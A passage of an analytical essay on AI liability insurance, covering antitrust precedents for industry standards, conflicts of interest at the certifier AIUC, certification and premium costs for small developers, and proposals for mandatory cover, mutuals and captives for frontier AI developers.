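The case never reached trial. In the *Settlement Agreement* (1995), the defendants admitted no wrongdoing and paid $36 million. According to NAAG, the association of state attorneys general, $21 million of this funded an institute to help public bodies and small businesses manage risk, and $5.2 million funded a risk database.

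The settlement's restrictions lasted five years. Hartford, Aetna, Allstate, CIGNA and General Re could comment on the Office's liability policies but could not take part in deciding their content. Most of the other reinsurers had to stay out of meetings about those policies, though they could send in their own views. The London reinsurers also promised not to force insurers to restrict their cover by agreeing with one another to refuse reinsurance for American pollution risks. Each could still exclude pollution from its own contracts.

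The insurers also gave up control of the Insurance Services Office. The Los Angeles Times' *Insurers End Antitrust Suit for $36 Million* (1994) reported that seven of the eleven members of its new board would come from outside the insurance industry. But current officials had chosen all the candidates, and some of the candidates had worked with insurers as agents or consultants. J. Robert Hunter, the Texas insurance commissioner, asked, "What's independent about a board selected by the insurers?" In 1996 the organization's directors voted to make it a for-profit company.

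The Office's 2026 exclusions for generative AI look similar to its pollution exclusion, since insurers had asked for both. But the AI exclusions are optional, so an insurer can keep using the standard policy without them, whereas in the 1980s the Office withdrew support for the policy that many insurers would have preferred to keep. A similar case over AI would need evidence that insurers or reinsurers had agreed to punish insurers that did not use the exclusions.

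### A packed vote and a planted question

Steel producers went further in *Allied Tube & Conduit Corp. v. Indian Head, Inc.* (1988), which concerned the National Electrical Code. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires inside walls, and claimed it was easier to bend and cheaper to install than steel. Builders had little use for it unless it was approved under the code, because many states and cities adopted the code as law and many insurers refused to cover buildings that did not comply.

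A panel of the NFPA, which writes the code, supported approval, which then needed only a simple majority at the NFPA's 1980 annual meeting. Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, and its allies recruited 230 people to join the NFPA and vote against plastic conduit. Allied alone recruited 155, including a sales director's wife. The steel producers spent more than $100,000 on fees and expenses, and group leaders directed the voters with walkie-talkies and hand signals. None of the recruits explained their opposition at the meeting, and the proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The NFPA's board rejected Indian Head's appeal, reasoning that the steel producers had circumvented the rules but not broken them.

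A jury awarded Indian Head $3.8 million for lost profits, an amount that American law triples in private competition cases. Allied argued that it had only been lobbying, because governments were going to adopt the code. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected this defence by seven votes to two. Companies may campaign for a law even if it would ruin a competitor, but they do not have the same freedom inside a private body where competitors set standards. The damages covered only the harm the code did through its own influence in the market, not the harm done by governments making it law.

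The steel producers' safety concerns may have been justified. Scientists worried that burning plastic conduit could release toxic fumes in tall buildings, and the jury accepted that Allied partly believed its product was safer. The 1984 code allowed plastic conduit only in buildings of fewer than three storeys. An AI company that packed a standards committee could likewise have a genuine safety concern and still have to pay damages.

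A company can also misuse a standard without changing its text. The U.S. Supreme Court case *American Society of Mechanical Engineers, Inc. v. Hydrolevel Corp.* (1982) involved a safety standard for boilers. A boiler can explode if it runs low on water, so the engineers' society (ASME) required a device that cut off the fuel in time. McDonnell & Miller dominated the market for these devices. Hydrolevel sold one that cut off the fuel after a short delay, and in 1971 it won over an important McDonnell & Miller customer.

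A McDonnell & Miller vice-president, John James, was vice-chairman of the ASME subcommittee that interpreted the rule. He and the subcommittee's chairman, T. R. Hardin, helped write a letter asking ASME whether a device with a delay was acceptable. ASME passed the letter to Hardin, who replied that a delay gave no assurance that the water would stay at a safe level. A member of ASME's staff signed the reply without checking it. McDonnell & Miller's salesmen told customers that Hydrolevel's device broke the code.

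Hardin's reasoning was wrong, because a device with a delay is safe if the installer places it high enough to cut off the fuel before the water gets too low. The original rule required a result, much like a maximum failure rate for an AI agent, but Hardin had turned it into a ban on one design.

ASME later confirmed that the code allowed delays, but customers remained wary. An internal investigation cleared everyone involved without finding out that James had helped write the question. By the time of the trial, Hydrolevel had sold everything it owned except the lawsuit. The Supreme Court held ASME liable because Hardin had acted with its apparent authority, even though he was not trying to benefit ASME. Justice Lewis Powell, dissenting, pointed out that ASME answered 20,000 to 30,000 questions a year about its boiler code and could face ruinous damages over one dishonest reply.

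The American Society of Civil Engineers' *Standards and Anti-Competitive Behavior* (2011) identifies Hardin as an executive of the insurer Hartford Steam Boiler, now HSB, which sells AI cover. The episode shows that an insurer's employee can help one manufacturer against another even when the insurer sells neither one's product. It is more than fifty years old and has no bearing on HSB's conduct today.

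### The rules in Europe

Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union bans agreements between companies, and decisions by their associations, that restrict competition and may affect trade between member states. An agreement escapes the ban if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and does not eliminate it from a large part of the market. EU law gives insurers no general exemption like the American one. The Court of Justice confirmed this in 1987, in a case about a German insurers' association that had recommended higher fire insurance premiums.

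From 1993 to 31 March 2017, insurers had a block exemption, a regulation that declares a type of agreement lawful in advance if it meets certain conditions. The version in force from 2003 to 2010 covered joint standards for security devices, such as burglar alarms. Insurers could agree on specifications if these were precise, technically justified and in proportion to the performance required. Any manufacturer had to be able to apply for approval, and each insurer had to remain free to accept other devices. These conditions would suit a joint standard for AI safeguards quite well, but the European Commission dropped the exemption for security device standards in 2010.

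The last version, in force from 2010 to 2017, protected some sharing of loss statistics and some pools in which insurers covered a risk together. It protected a pool for an entirely new kind of risk for three years, whatever the pool's market share. A pool for AI catastrophes might have qualified. Insurers must now assess for themselves whether such a pool complies with Article 101, and they may be fined if they are wrong.

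Under the European Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors, a standard is normally lawful if everyone in the market can take part in writing it, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to follow it, and companies can get access to it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms. If a standard fails one of these conditions, the organisations that wrote it have to examine its actual effect on competition. An AI safety standard that is voluntary on paper could still fail the third condition in practice if all the main insurers had agreed to require it.

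The guidelines treat shared contract terms in a similar way, but warn about terms that define the product itself. Insurance policies are an example, because the wording is most of what the customer buys. If every insurer used the same AI exclusion, companies could compare prices but could not buy cover for the excluded risks.

Article 101 covers agreements between companies, so it may not apply when one company writes a standard alone. Article 102 bans companies from abusing a dominant position, but a new company in a small market is unlikely to have one.

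### AIUC and its investors

Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* cites another critic, Zack Korman, who argues that AIUC has a conflict of interest at every step because it controls everything from the standard to the insurance. AIUC could favour its own insurance customers or pass weak agents to sell more policies. Zeltser adds that companies can meet some of the safety requirements with documents alone, which would make favouritism harder to detect than it would be with a numerical score.

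AIUC also has personal ties to AI companies. The table draws on *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?* (Goldman, 2025), a Fortune report on AIUC's launch.

| Person | Role at AIUC | Tie to AI companies |
|---|---|---|
| Rune Kvist | Co-founder and chief executive | Anthropic's first product and go-to-market employee, in 2022 |
| Rajiv Dattani | Co-founder | Former chief operating officer of METR, a nonprofit that tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models before release |
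| Ben Mann | Investor | Co-founder of Anthropic |
| Nat Friedman | Led the first investment round | Joined Meta's AI laboratory soon afterwards |

These ties could matter if AIUC had to choose between a rule that suited Anthropic's models and one that suited everyone, but so far there is little sign that they have. AIUC-1 sets no requirements for foundation-model developers, which saves Anthropic and its competitors the same amount of work. AIUC also has a legitimate reason to leave those developers out, because the standard is for agents. A past job is a weaker tie than a shareholding, and Mann invested as an individual. Goldman does not report the size of Mann's stake or any investment by Anthropic itself.

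Kvist told Goldman that AI needs independent testers, as cars do: "It's not Toyota that does the car crash testing". AIUC is independent in the sense that it does not sell AI agents. But unlike the insurers' institute that crash-tests American cars, AIUC also sells insurance.

A seller of AI agents that advises AIUC on the standard could recommend a safeguard that it already has and its competitors lack. If AIUC makes the decisions itself, nobody can pack a vote, but a company that objects to a new requirement depends on AIUC to take its objection seriously. The American antitrust exemption for insurance probably doesn't cover these arrangements, because software companies and auditors take part. An ordinary court would then have to weigh the arrangements' benefits against any harm.

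These are risks, and nobody has shown that AIUC or its advisers have broken competition law. Neither Zeltser nor Goldman mentions a complaint or an official inquiry. No court or competition authority has publicly ruled against an AI insurance standard, though authorities often investigate in private and the market is very new. AIUC-1 faces competition from other standards, and most developers can still sell their products without it. A legal challenge would be much stronger if insurers agreed to accept only AIUC-1 certificates.

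Trout and colleagues want reinsurers to encourage insurers to recognise certain standards, possibly as a minimum requirement for cover. AIUC, the lead author's employer, would gain if its own standard, AIUC-1, were one of them. A reinsurer that adopts this policy alone has made no agreement with its competitors. If several adopt it together, they will need a good argument that the benefits outweigh the harm, unless they can use the American exemption, which has no equivalent in Europe.

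### What insurers can usefully share

Insurers have good reasons to cooperate on AI. Suppose 1% of companies with a certain type of AI agent make a claim each year. An insurer with 100 such policyholders will see about one claim a year and learn almost nothing from it. If it shares records with other insurers that together have 10,000 such policyholders, it can learn from about 100 claims a year. Small and new insurers gain most from this, so shared data can increase competition.

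Trout and colleagues argue that cover for AI agents could reach billions of dollars per company by 2030, but only if insurers build a shared incident database, common definitions and models of large-scale accidents. They also expect any advantage from private claims data to disappear quickly as AI changes, which gives large insurers less reason to withhold it.

Insurers can share information about losses without agreeing on prices. In 1989, the Insurance Services Office began replacing its recommended premiums with estimates of future claims payments, according to its *ISO Celebrates Its Silver Anniversary*. For an AI agent, the estimate from shared records might be $500,000 a year in claims. Each insurer could then add its own costs and profit, so one might charge $900,000 and another $1.2 million. If they also told one another what they planned to charge, they would be close to fixing prices.

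Even a useful database can keep competitors out if its owners control who may use it. In 2022 the European Commission closed a case against Insurance Ireland, an association whose members shared records of claims. The Commission was concerned that the association had made it harder for some insurers to enter the Irish motor insurance market by delaying or refusing them access. Insurance Ireland promised access on fair and transparent terms, and the Commission did not find that it had broken the law. A shared database of AI incidents would need similar terms from the start, especially if the insurers that owned it competed with new agencies.

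Common wording also has benefits. A buyer can compare two policies more easily if both define an "AI agent" the same way, and courts can settle the meaning once. Insurers can agree on the definition without agreeing on whether to cover the risk.

### How to keep a standard open

The Supreme Court warned in *Allied Tube* that an association cannot protect its members merely by adopting rules and following them. The rules have to stop members with a commercial interest from controlling the result. A standards body for AI agents could give each company one vote, close its membership list well before a meeting, and limit any one group's share of the votes. It could also publish objections and its answers to them, and let outsiders hear appeals. To prevent another *Hydrolevel*, it could require people who interpret the standard to declare their interests, and have someone with no such interest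 check each reply.

American law gives standards bodies a reason to follow open and balanced procedures. Under a 2004 act, those that do so and notify the authorities may have to pay only actual damages instead of triple damages. A company that makes the final decision on its own standard might not qualify.

Open procedures are slow, however, and AIUC revises its standard every quarter. As a compromise, an open committee could set the maximum failure rate while a small technical team updates the attacks. The team could publish its method and some of its past tests, so a developer that failed could check whether the new attacks favoured a competitor's design.

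A numerical limit will not work for every safeguard. Investigators need logs after a failure, for example, but logs do not prevent one. For logs, the standard can describe what they must show and accept any product that records it, instead of naming one supplier's software.

Insurers can also accept several standards, so that no single standard's owner can keep a developer out of the market. Developers may then choose the easiest one. Insurers could look for signs of this by comparing claims under each standard. If 1,000 holders of one certificate make 20 claims in a year and 1,000 similar holders of another make 40, the difference is unlikely to be chance. Few AI insurers have that many policyholders yet, so most would need to pool their records.

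The most direct remedy for AIUC's conflicts would be to separate the standard from the insurance business, much as Underwriters Laboratories separated from the insurers that founded it. The drawback is that an organisation that loses nothing when a certified agent fails has less reason to be strict, which is why AIUC's founders argue for keeping the two together. Their argument would be stronger if AIUC paid a fixed share of claims itself and published how much.

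Smaller steps would help in the meantime. An outside body could accredit the auditors, and AIUC could keep its testers' results from its own underwriters until a developer applied for a policy. Developers could also have the right to take their full test reports to any insurer. This would let competing insurers judge the same evidence and would cost AIUC very little.

Open committees still favour companies that can afford to attend. A large developer can send an engineer and a lawyer to every meeting, but a start-up with five employees may not hear of a new requirement until it renews its insurance.

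## What insurance requirements cost smaller developers

Suppose a start-up sells a customer-service agent, earns $1 million a year and learns at renewal that its insurer now wants an AI certificate. Part of what it will have to pay reflects the harm its agent could do. If the agent can lose customers' money, a higher premium at least puts the cost of that risk on the firm that creates it. The rest is overhead, such as an auditor's minimum fee, which the firm would owe even if its product were harmless. Overhead can push a small firm out of the market without making anyone safer.

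### Certificates and policies at published prices

ISO 42001, the international standard for managing AI, has the most published prices. Elevate Consult, a consultancy that helps companies get certified, puts the auditor's fee at $7,000 to $20,000 for firms with up to 50 staff.

| Staff | Total cost of a first certificate | Cost per employee |
|---|---|---|
| 50–200 | $85,000–150,000 | $1,700 falling to $750 |
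| 200–500 | $180,000–320,000 | $900 falling to $640 |
| Over 500 | $350,000–650,000 | $700 or less |

The last column assumes that the smallest firm in each group pays the lowest price. A company with 5,000 staff that paid $650,000 would spend only $130 per employee.

Vendors of compliance software quote less. Vanta's *Preparing for ISO 42001 certification* prices each step separately, and Vouch's *Startup Insurance Costs in 2026* (2026) gives typical premiums across more than 3,000 start-ups. Vanta sells software for getting certified and Vouch arranges insurance for start-ups. Together, their figures give a rough first-year bill for the five-person firm:

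| Item | Low | High |
|---|---|---|
| Checking what the firm lacks | $3,000 | $10,000 |
| Putting the missing controls in place | $10,000 | $40,000 |
| Certification audit | $5,000 | $20,000 |
| Professional liability premium | $1,300 | $12,400 |
| Cyber premium | $1,000 | $8,800 |
| **Total** | **$20,300** | **$91,200** |

That is between 2% and 9% of the start-up's revenue. Vanta expects upkeep to cost $3,000 to $10,000 in later years, so the total would fall to between $5,300 and $31,200. The insurance prices are for ordinary policies, and separate AI cover would cost extra.

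AIUC-1 does not get cheaper in later years, because it requires an audit every year and tests every quarter. Suppose that audits, tests, staff time and premiums cost $140,000 a year. That is 14% of revenue for a start-up with revenue of $1 million and 0.014% for a company with revenue of $1 billion. The actual gap would be somewhat smaller, because the larger company has more systems to audit and would pay more. But even a $650,000 certificate would take only 0.065% of its revenue. The start-up's certificate, at $70,000 in the table's high column, would take 7%, more than 100 times the share.

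Companies that already hold other certificates also pay less for the next one, and new firms rarely have any. CertBetter's *ISO 42001 Cost*, by an Australian consultant, describes a healthcare company that spent $35,000 because it already had two ISO certificates, while a similar company without any would have spent $70,000 to $90,000.

### Why small policies are expensive to sell

An underwriter may need as much time to understand a start-up's agent as a large company's, but the start-up pays a much smaller premium to cover that work. In The Cognitive Revolution's podcast *Underwriting Superintelligence*, AIUC co-founder Rajiv Dattani puts AI losses in the thousands or tens of thousands of dollars for smaller companies and nearer a million for large ones. The podcast's host has invested in AIUC.

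Suppose the start-up has a 2% chance each year of a $25,000 claim, so its claims average $500 a year. If properly reviewing the agent costs the insurer $3,000, the premium has to be at least $3,500, seven times the average claims. The insurer can make that its minimum premium and lose many small customers, or it can skip the review and charge perhaps $1,000, in which case careful and careless firms pay the same. Even with a review, a safeguard that halved the risk would save only $250 a year in claims, which leaves little room for a discount.

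Insurers seem to sell ordinary start-up cover without much inspection. Corgi, which insures start-ups, advertises general, professional and cyber liability cover with $1 million limits for a total of $2,000 to $4,000 a year.

According to Vouch's *How Much Does Business Insurance Cost for AI Companies?* (2025), AI companies should expect to pay more than other software firms with the same number of staff, but the guide gives no figure for the difference. Underwriters may raise the price or add an exclusion if a company cannot explain its model's data sources. A start-up that rents a foundation model often can't do this, because only the provider knows what went into the training data.

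A new firm also has no claims history. Vouch calls a clean record one of the most reliable ways to keep premiums down, and a start-up needs years to build one. Basing premiums on test results, as Trout and colleagues propose, would help a start-up because its new agent can be given the same test as one that has been on the market for five years.

### Between the customer and the model provider

CSIS reports that business customers routinely refuse suppliers that cannot prove they have the relevant insurance. Vouch says customers' contracts often determine how much professional liability cover a start-up buys. Most start-ups begin with a $1 million limit, but those that serve large companies may need $5 million to $10 million or more. Armilla, which sells AI cover, says large buyers now ask AI vendors for proof of insurance before signing.

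Customers have a good reason to require insurance. A bank could lose $5 million through a faulty agent, whoever built it, and a five-person firm with $200,000 in its account could not cover the loss. The requirement therefore reflects risk more than overhead, even though it is much harder for a start-up to meet than for a large supplier.

The start-up cannot pass the risk back to its model provider, because providers usually cap their liability at twelve months of fees. Suppose the start-up pays $30,000 a year for its model, and a fault in the model makes it owe the bank $1 million. It can recover at most $30,000 from the provider. Its insurer may not pay the rest, since Trout and colleagues advise insurers to exclude, for now, losses from failures at model providers. The start-up would then be $970,000 short and go bankrupt, and the bank would bear most of the loss it thought its supplier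 had insured.

CSIS cites a December 2025 study by the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, which found that standard contracts leave small and medium-sized businesses with liability that neither the model's developer nor the largest deployers will accept. A large deployer can at least absorb the cost.

A small firm also has little power to resist an AI exclusion. A large company's broker can ask several insurers to remove it, but a firm that pays $3,000 a year generally has to accept the standard form. This mattered less at the end of 2025, when Trout reported that brokers still expected existing policies to cover most of the AI losses seen so far, but the standard American exclusions came into use in January 2026.

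Some insurers now sell small firms a replacement. HSB designed its AI liability cover for small and medium-sized businesses, and gives the example of an appliance shop whose chatbot writes faulty instructions for installing a dishwasher, which leads to a flood in a customer's kitchen. A business can get the cover only if its insurer has partnered with HSB. The policy covers injury, property damage and wrongs such as defamation that result from the policyholder's use of AI. It would suit the appliance shop better than the start-up that sold it the chatbot, because the start-up's customers are more likely to lose money than to suffer those harms.

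Firms that can find specialist products have more choice, but they have to read the wording closely. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines 14 products and endorsements that name AI. It relies mostly on insurers' public statements, and warns that these may differ from what a policy would pay. A small developer may not have a lawyer to check the wording, as a large company does, and may discover what its policy excludes only when it makes a claim.

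In Europe, insurance costs may most affect firms that use AI without developing it. Riedenstein (2025) reports in *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* that Kai Zenner, a European Parliament aide, warned that European companies could become less competitive if insurers set the rules instead of the EU. Small European companies mostly use or build on other firms' AI, and may give it up if cover becomes too expensive.

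### Developers that can pay from their own funds

The largest developers can afford any audit, but insurers won't sell them enough cover. OpenAI's policies reportedly pay up to $300 million. Aon's Kevin Kalinich, quoted by CSIS, says the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity for the providers of leading models.

Anthropic's copyright settlement was five times as large. Ross (2026) reports that in September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or roughly $3,000 a book, to settle authors' claims that it had pirated about half a million books to train its chatbot. According to CSIS, Anthropic is paying from its own balance sheet. An insurer might have refused to pay anyway, because liability policies commonly exclude deliberate wrongdoing.

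Both companies have reportedly considered setting up a captive, an insurance company that a firm owns to insure itself. Microsoft, Meta and Google have used captives for some of their cyber and platform risks. The leading laboratories may be able to insure themselves, but smaller organisations may not, according to a paper by Miranda Bogen and Tina Park of the Center for Democracy & Technology. Dawson and Wahl (2026) describe the paper in *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market*, an article for Armilla.

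A developer that insures itself through a captive also avoids having an outside underwriter who could read its test results, demand precautions or refuse coverage. The captive's managers answer to the company whose risks they are supposed to judge. If the captive buys reinsurance, the reinsurer can ask questions, but it has a stake only in the part of the risk it takes on. Insurers could therefore check a five-person firm's email assistant more closely than a model that could cause a $5 billion accident.

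This is less alarming if the developer has a lot of its own money at stake. The developer with $6 billion in assets had good reason to take the $1 million precaution without any insurer, and self-insurance adds no moral hazard because nobody else bears the loss. But self-insurance doesn't help if a developer has underestimated its own risk. An outside insurer might have noticed the mistake and would have had a financial reason to point it out.

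### Developers of open-weight models

Most ways of pricing AI insurance don't work for a developer that gives its model away. Insurers usually estimate exposure from revenue or use. A university group that publishes an open-weight model may have no revenue, and it cannot count the conversations people have with the model on their own computers. If an insurer offered the group a policy for $20,000 a year, the group would have no customers to pass the cost on to.

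The group could not meet many of the usual conditions either. It cannot monitor users, log what the model does or stop someone from removing the safeguards. If it finds a serious flaw, it can publish a corrected version but cannot recall the copies already in use. AIUC-1 is little help because it covers only agents.

*Operational Agency* (2026), a legal paper that proposes a way to trace blame for harm caused by AI systems, acknowledges that compliance costs burden small firms and open-source projects. It favors targeted help to address this.

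Insurers can more easily cover the companies that use open-weight models. A clinic that runs one on its own computers knows what it uses the model for and can keep logs. It can also keep the exact version it tested so that investigators can examine it after an accident, whereas the provider of a hosted model may have withdrawn that version. Insurance for deployers would therefore cover many routine errors. It would not cover harm caused by a criminal who downloads the model, because criminals don't buy liability insurance. A law that required developers to insure against such misuse could stop all but the richest from publishing their models.

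### How insurance can help a small firm compete

Insurance can also get a small developer into the market. The legal scholar Anat Lior argued in 2021 that it lets small firms take risks they could not carry alone. AI suppliers benefit largely because insurance reassures their customers.

Suppose a start-up with $500,000 in assets competes with a well-known company for a contract. The contract would earn the start-up $100,000 a year but carries a 1% yearly chance of a $2 million claim. The customer knows that the start-up, if uninsured, could pay only a quarter of such a claim, and may prefer the well-known company even at a higher price. If the start-up buys a $2 million policy for $40,000, the customer can expect full payment from either supplier, provided the policy covers the loss. The start-up still makes $60,000, whereas it might have made nothing without insurance.

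A certificate can similarly reassure customers about quality. Rune Kvist of AIUC compares AIUC-1 to SOC 2, an audit report on how a company protects its customers' data. According to Fortune, SOC 2 gave start-ups a way to show large buyers that they could be trusted. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that without audits, buyers cannot tell careful developers, who pay for safety, from careless ones, who make the same claims at less expense. The paper is about the largest developers, but the argument is stronger for an unknown start-up, which has no reputation to rely on.

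The published success stories do not come from small companies. VentureBeat reports that AIUC has worked with Ada and Cognition to help them win large customers, but each was already worth more than $1 billion. Konrad (2025), in *Can Insurance Help AI Startups Grow?*, found that founders' reactions to AIUC's launch ranged from optimism to complaints of a "new racket" that start-ups would have to pay for.

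Which of them is right depends on how much revenue the certificate brings in. If the start-up keeps 70 cents of each extra dollar it earns, it needs $200,000 a year in new contracts to recover a $140,000 bill, which a single bank might provide. The advantage will shrink as competitors get the same certificate, while the bill stays the same. A start-up that sells only to small shops, which never ask for a certificate, would lose money on it from the beginning.

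### What small firms pay for cyber insurance

Cyber insurance is the closest test of whether small firms can get cover for a new digital risk, and the result is fairly encouraging. Nearly half of the start-ups in Vouch's data buy it, at a median premium of about $2,900 a year. External scans let insurers check such firms cheaply.

These figures cover only firms that bought insurance, so they don't show how many others were refused or found the price too high. Some of the firms without cyber cover may not need it yet, since Vouch suggests buying it at the first customer contract. But even in Germany's well-established market, larger firms are more likely to be insured.

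AI could also make cyber insurance more expensive for small firms. William Altman of CyberCube, which models cyber risk for insurers, told CSIS readers that criminals used to leave many small firms alone because a ransomware attack needed a team, and the team's pay limited "who was worth attacking". An AI agent that does the team's work makes a small business a worthwhile target.

AI insurance may be harder to make cheap than cyber insurance. A cyber insurer can ask every applicant for multi-factor authentication, which a small firm can turn on in an afternoon because its email provider has already built it. But whether an AI agent gives safe answers depends on the product, so each product needs its own tests.

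### Ways to lower the cost, and who pays for them

Insurers could start by asking less of products that can do little harm. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, suggests that businesses begin with basic risk management and improve it over time, with insurance tied to evidence of that work. Scaling the requirements by firm size alone would be a mistake. A five-person company whose agent moves money between bank accounts needs more checks than a large company whose agent suggests meeting times. Insurers would have to pay someone to sort products by risk, and when they put a dangerous product in the category with lighter requirements, they and the people it harmed would bear the losses.

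Certifying one product instead of a whole company also saves money, but the certificate does not cover the company's other AI. CertBetter describes a manufacturer in Perth that paid $18,000 for an audit of only its system for predicting machine breakdowns.

Automated assessment can cut the cost of the $3,000 review, because an insurer that has paid for the software spends very little on each additional applicant. Testudo's chief executive told Ross that the company can quote a price within an hour, using broad facts about the applicant's business, its base model and what it uses the model for. Klaimee, a start-up that insures AI agents, promises an answer in 24 hours. It scans public data, asks 30 questions about how the firm governs its agent, and attacks the agent with more than 100 probes.

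A quick test can reliably catch only frequent failures. If an agent passes all 100 probes, the insurer can be 95% confident that it would fail fewer than about 3% of similar ones, but an agent that fails 2% of them could still pass. That much testing may be enough for a policy with a $100,000 limit, but a bank that wants $5 million of cover should expect more.

Usage-based premiums would spare a new firm from paying for customers it does not yet have. The bank agent in the earlier pricing example cost $1.5 million to insure for two million conversations, or 75 cents each. At that rate, a start-up with 10,000 conversations would pay $7,500, and its premium would grow with its sales. The insurer still has to pay for a review of the product at the start, and it loses that money if the start-up fails within months. It therefore has to charge a little more per conversation, so the firms that grow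 cover the cost of reviewing those that fail. Usage-based pricing also would not reduce what a firm pays its auditor.

Small firms could share that bill by buying as a group. If 50 start-ups with similar agents split the cost of one $200,000 set of tests, each would pay $4,000, plus the cost of running the tests on its own product. In the United States, a 1986 law lets businesses with similar liability risks buy insurance together across state lines. But careful members subsidise careless ones unless the insurer sets each premium separately. If all 50 agents run on the same foundation model, they may fail together, so an insurer would probably want to cap its total payout to the group.

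A firm that every insurer refuses needs a different remedy, such as the residual-market pools that American states have for drivers. Insurers have to accept the applicants or share the losses, usually in proportion to how much car insurance each sells. Suppose a similar pool for AI developers collected $10 million in premiums and paid out $16 million. If its member insurers sold $600 million of other AI cover, they could recover the $6 million by charging those policyholders 1% more. If they sold only $60 million, the increase would be 10%, and some insurers might leave the market to avoid it.

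A pool also has to accept firms that insurers had good reason to refuse. If it charges them too little, it keeps dangerous products on sale and removes the pressure to fix them. A pool that charged the full cost of the risk and required basic tests would be safer, but would help fewer firms. A pool seems premature while AI insurance is still a small market and most developers can operate without a separate AI policy.

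Governments could instead subsidise the overhead. Paying $20,000 towards an audit for each of 1,000 start-ups would cost $20 million. The start-ups would still pay premiums that reflected their risk, so they would still have a reason to reduce it. Subsidising premiums would be simpler to run but would weaken that incentive, especially if the subsidy covered a fixed share of the price. A firm that had half its premium paid would keep only half of any discount it earned.

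China's government is promoting AI insurance. On 2 March 2026, four government bodies issued 20 guidelines on insurance for science and technology, with AI among the priorities. According to CSIS, the guidelines call for specialised insurance policies and a national system of reserves to support them, with pilot zones around Beijing, in the Yangtze River Delta and in the Greater Bay Area. The state-controlled PICC, China's largest property and casualty insurer, already sells cover for claims that AI-generated content infringed a copyright, misused someone's likeness or damaged a reputation.

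CSIS says that Chinese firms, unlike American small businesses, "face no such squeeze", but its evidence does not fully support the claim. Premiums for technology insurance in China reportedly grew by about 44% in 2025, against 7.4% for insurance as a whole, but that was before the guidelines, and the figure doesn't show how much of the cover went to small AI developers. CSIS also gives no budget for the reserves and does not say who will fund them. If state-controlled insurers charge too little to cover the expected losses, the Chinese public will eventually pay the difference, and developers will have less reason to prevent those losses.

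## Compulsory insurance, developer-owned insurers and state backstops

Governments can require AI developers to buy insurance, push them to set up their own insurer, or promise public money for losses that nobody else can pay. Most of the designs below are proposals, but American nuclear plants have operated under one of them for almost seventy years.

| Design | Who must take part | What it covers | Who sets the safety requirements | Who pays above the limit |
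|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad, shallow mandate | Many developers and deployers | Mostly routine harm, up to about $100 million | Competing insurers | The firm until its money runs out, then the victims |
| Narrow, deep mandate | A few leading developers | Named catastrophes, up to $2 billion or more | One specialised insurer | The same, unless the state steps in |
| Licensed verification | The largest developers | Nothing | Government in outline, private verifiers in detail | The developer owes the whole loss |
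| Nuclear layers | Operators of power reactors | Harm to the public from a nuclear accident | A regulator, the insurers and the operators' own institute | Congress decides |
| Catastrophe bonds | Nobody, unless a regulator insists | A defined AI disaster, up to about $500 million at first | Whoever writes a safety index | The developer, then the victims |
| Government indemnity | Developers of models above a size threshold | Losses too large for insurers | Government, using experts' estimates of risk | The state, while it can |

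### Trout's two mandates

Trout compares two laws that would require companies to carry liability insurance for AI. The first is broad but shallow: many developers and deployers would have to buy about $100 million of cover for a wide range of harms, with many exclusions, and could buy it from almost any insurer.

Insurers could supply this cover. Trout expects several large specialists to compete for the business. Uncertainty would raise premiums, but insurers would also have reason to lower them to win customers and collect claims data. If the law set no minimum financial-strength rating, weak insurers might undercut the rest, though he doubts the effect would be large. Insurers would also remove AI cover from their older policies faster and sell it separately, so businesses would at least know what cover they had bought.

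The mandate would do little about catastrophes. Insurers would exclude them if the law allowed it, and even if it did not, $100 million would be too small a stake to justify permanent staff to model them. One insider told Trout that insurers might at best form a working group, and at worst add the task to "someone's already crowded desk". The judgment-proof developer in the earlier example has a 1-in-1,000 yearly chance of a $5 billion accident. Under this mandate, the $1 million precaution would be worth only $75,000 a year to that developer.

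Small firms would bear most of the burden, because a start-up would have to buy a policy and pay its overhead, while Google DeepMind or Microsoft could satisfy the law through its own captive insurer. The insurance market would stay fairly open, because many insurers can afford to offer limits this low.

Trout prefers a narrow mandate with a coverage limit of $2 billion or more. Only the few developers at the frontier would have to buy cover, and only for named catastrophes, such as failures of critical infrastructure, attacks with biological or nuclear weapons, and widespread failures of AI agents. The insurer would need an AM Best rating of about A or better, and a captive owned by a single company would not qualify. If the premium matched the risk, the same precaution would save the developer about $1.03 million a year, slightly more than it costs.

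This preference doesn't obviously serve Trout's employer, AIUC, which sells cover of up to $50 million for AI agents and would probably gain more customers from the broad mandate.

Trout would bar captives, which are insurers owned by the developers they cover, because their managers answer to the developer. Those managers are unlikely to slow the developer down in a race for market share or pay for research that helps its competitors. A lower rating would also do a captive little harm, since it sells to nobody else. If the largest developers insured themselves, the others would have to find cover in a market too small to interest insurers.

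The ban would give the richest developers less reason to be careful unless their insurers inspect or price well, a drawback Trout does not dwell on. A developer with $100 billion in assets and no outside insurance would pay for all of a $5 billion accident. With a $2 billion policy, its insurer would pay 40% of that.

### A mutual or a forced pool

Trout expects that insurers will not supply cover much above $500 million. He does not want the mandate to halt AI development because developers cannot get insurance, so he proposes that governments put pressure on the industry in two ways.

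They would encourage the developers to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If the developers failed to agree, the government would create a joint underwriting association, a pool through which it can force insurers to share a risk none of them wants. The pool would charge more than a mutual, which returns any surplus to its members. Trout thinks the pool would also invest less in safety than a mutual, though more than competing insurers would.

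Insurers would charge 6% to 10% of the limit for smaller policies. At that rate, $2 billion of cover would cost a developer $120 million to $200 million a year. If five developers formed a mutual and each paid $160 million, it would collect $800 million in its first year. If one member then caused a $2 billion catastrophe, the mutual would be $1.2 billion short. Its members would have to put in at least another $240 million each at the start, promise to pay it after an accident, or find a reinsurer.

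Members of a mutual have a reason to watch one another because they share losses. If five developers split a $2 billion loss equally, four careful ones would pay $1.6 billion, or $400 million each, for the fifth one's mistake. They would also know better than any outside underwriter what to look for, and could lend engineers to the mutual, as nuclear operators do to their inspection body. Trout writes that nearly all the prominent cases in which insurers improved safety involve mutuals.

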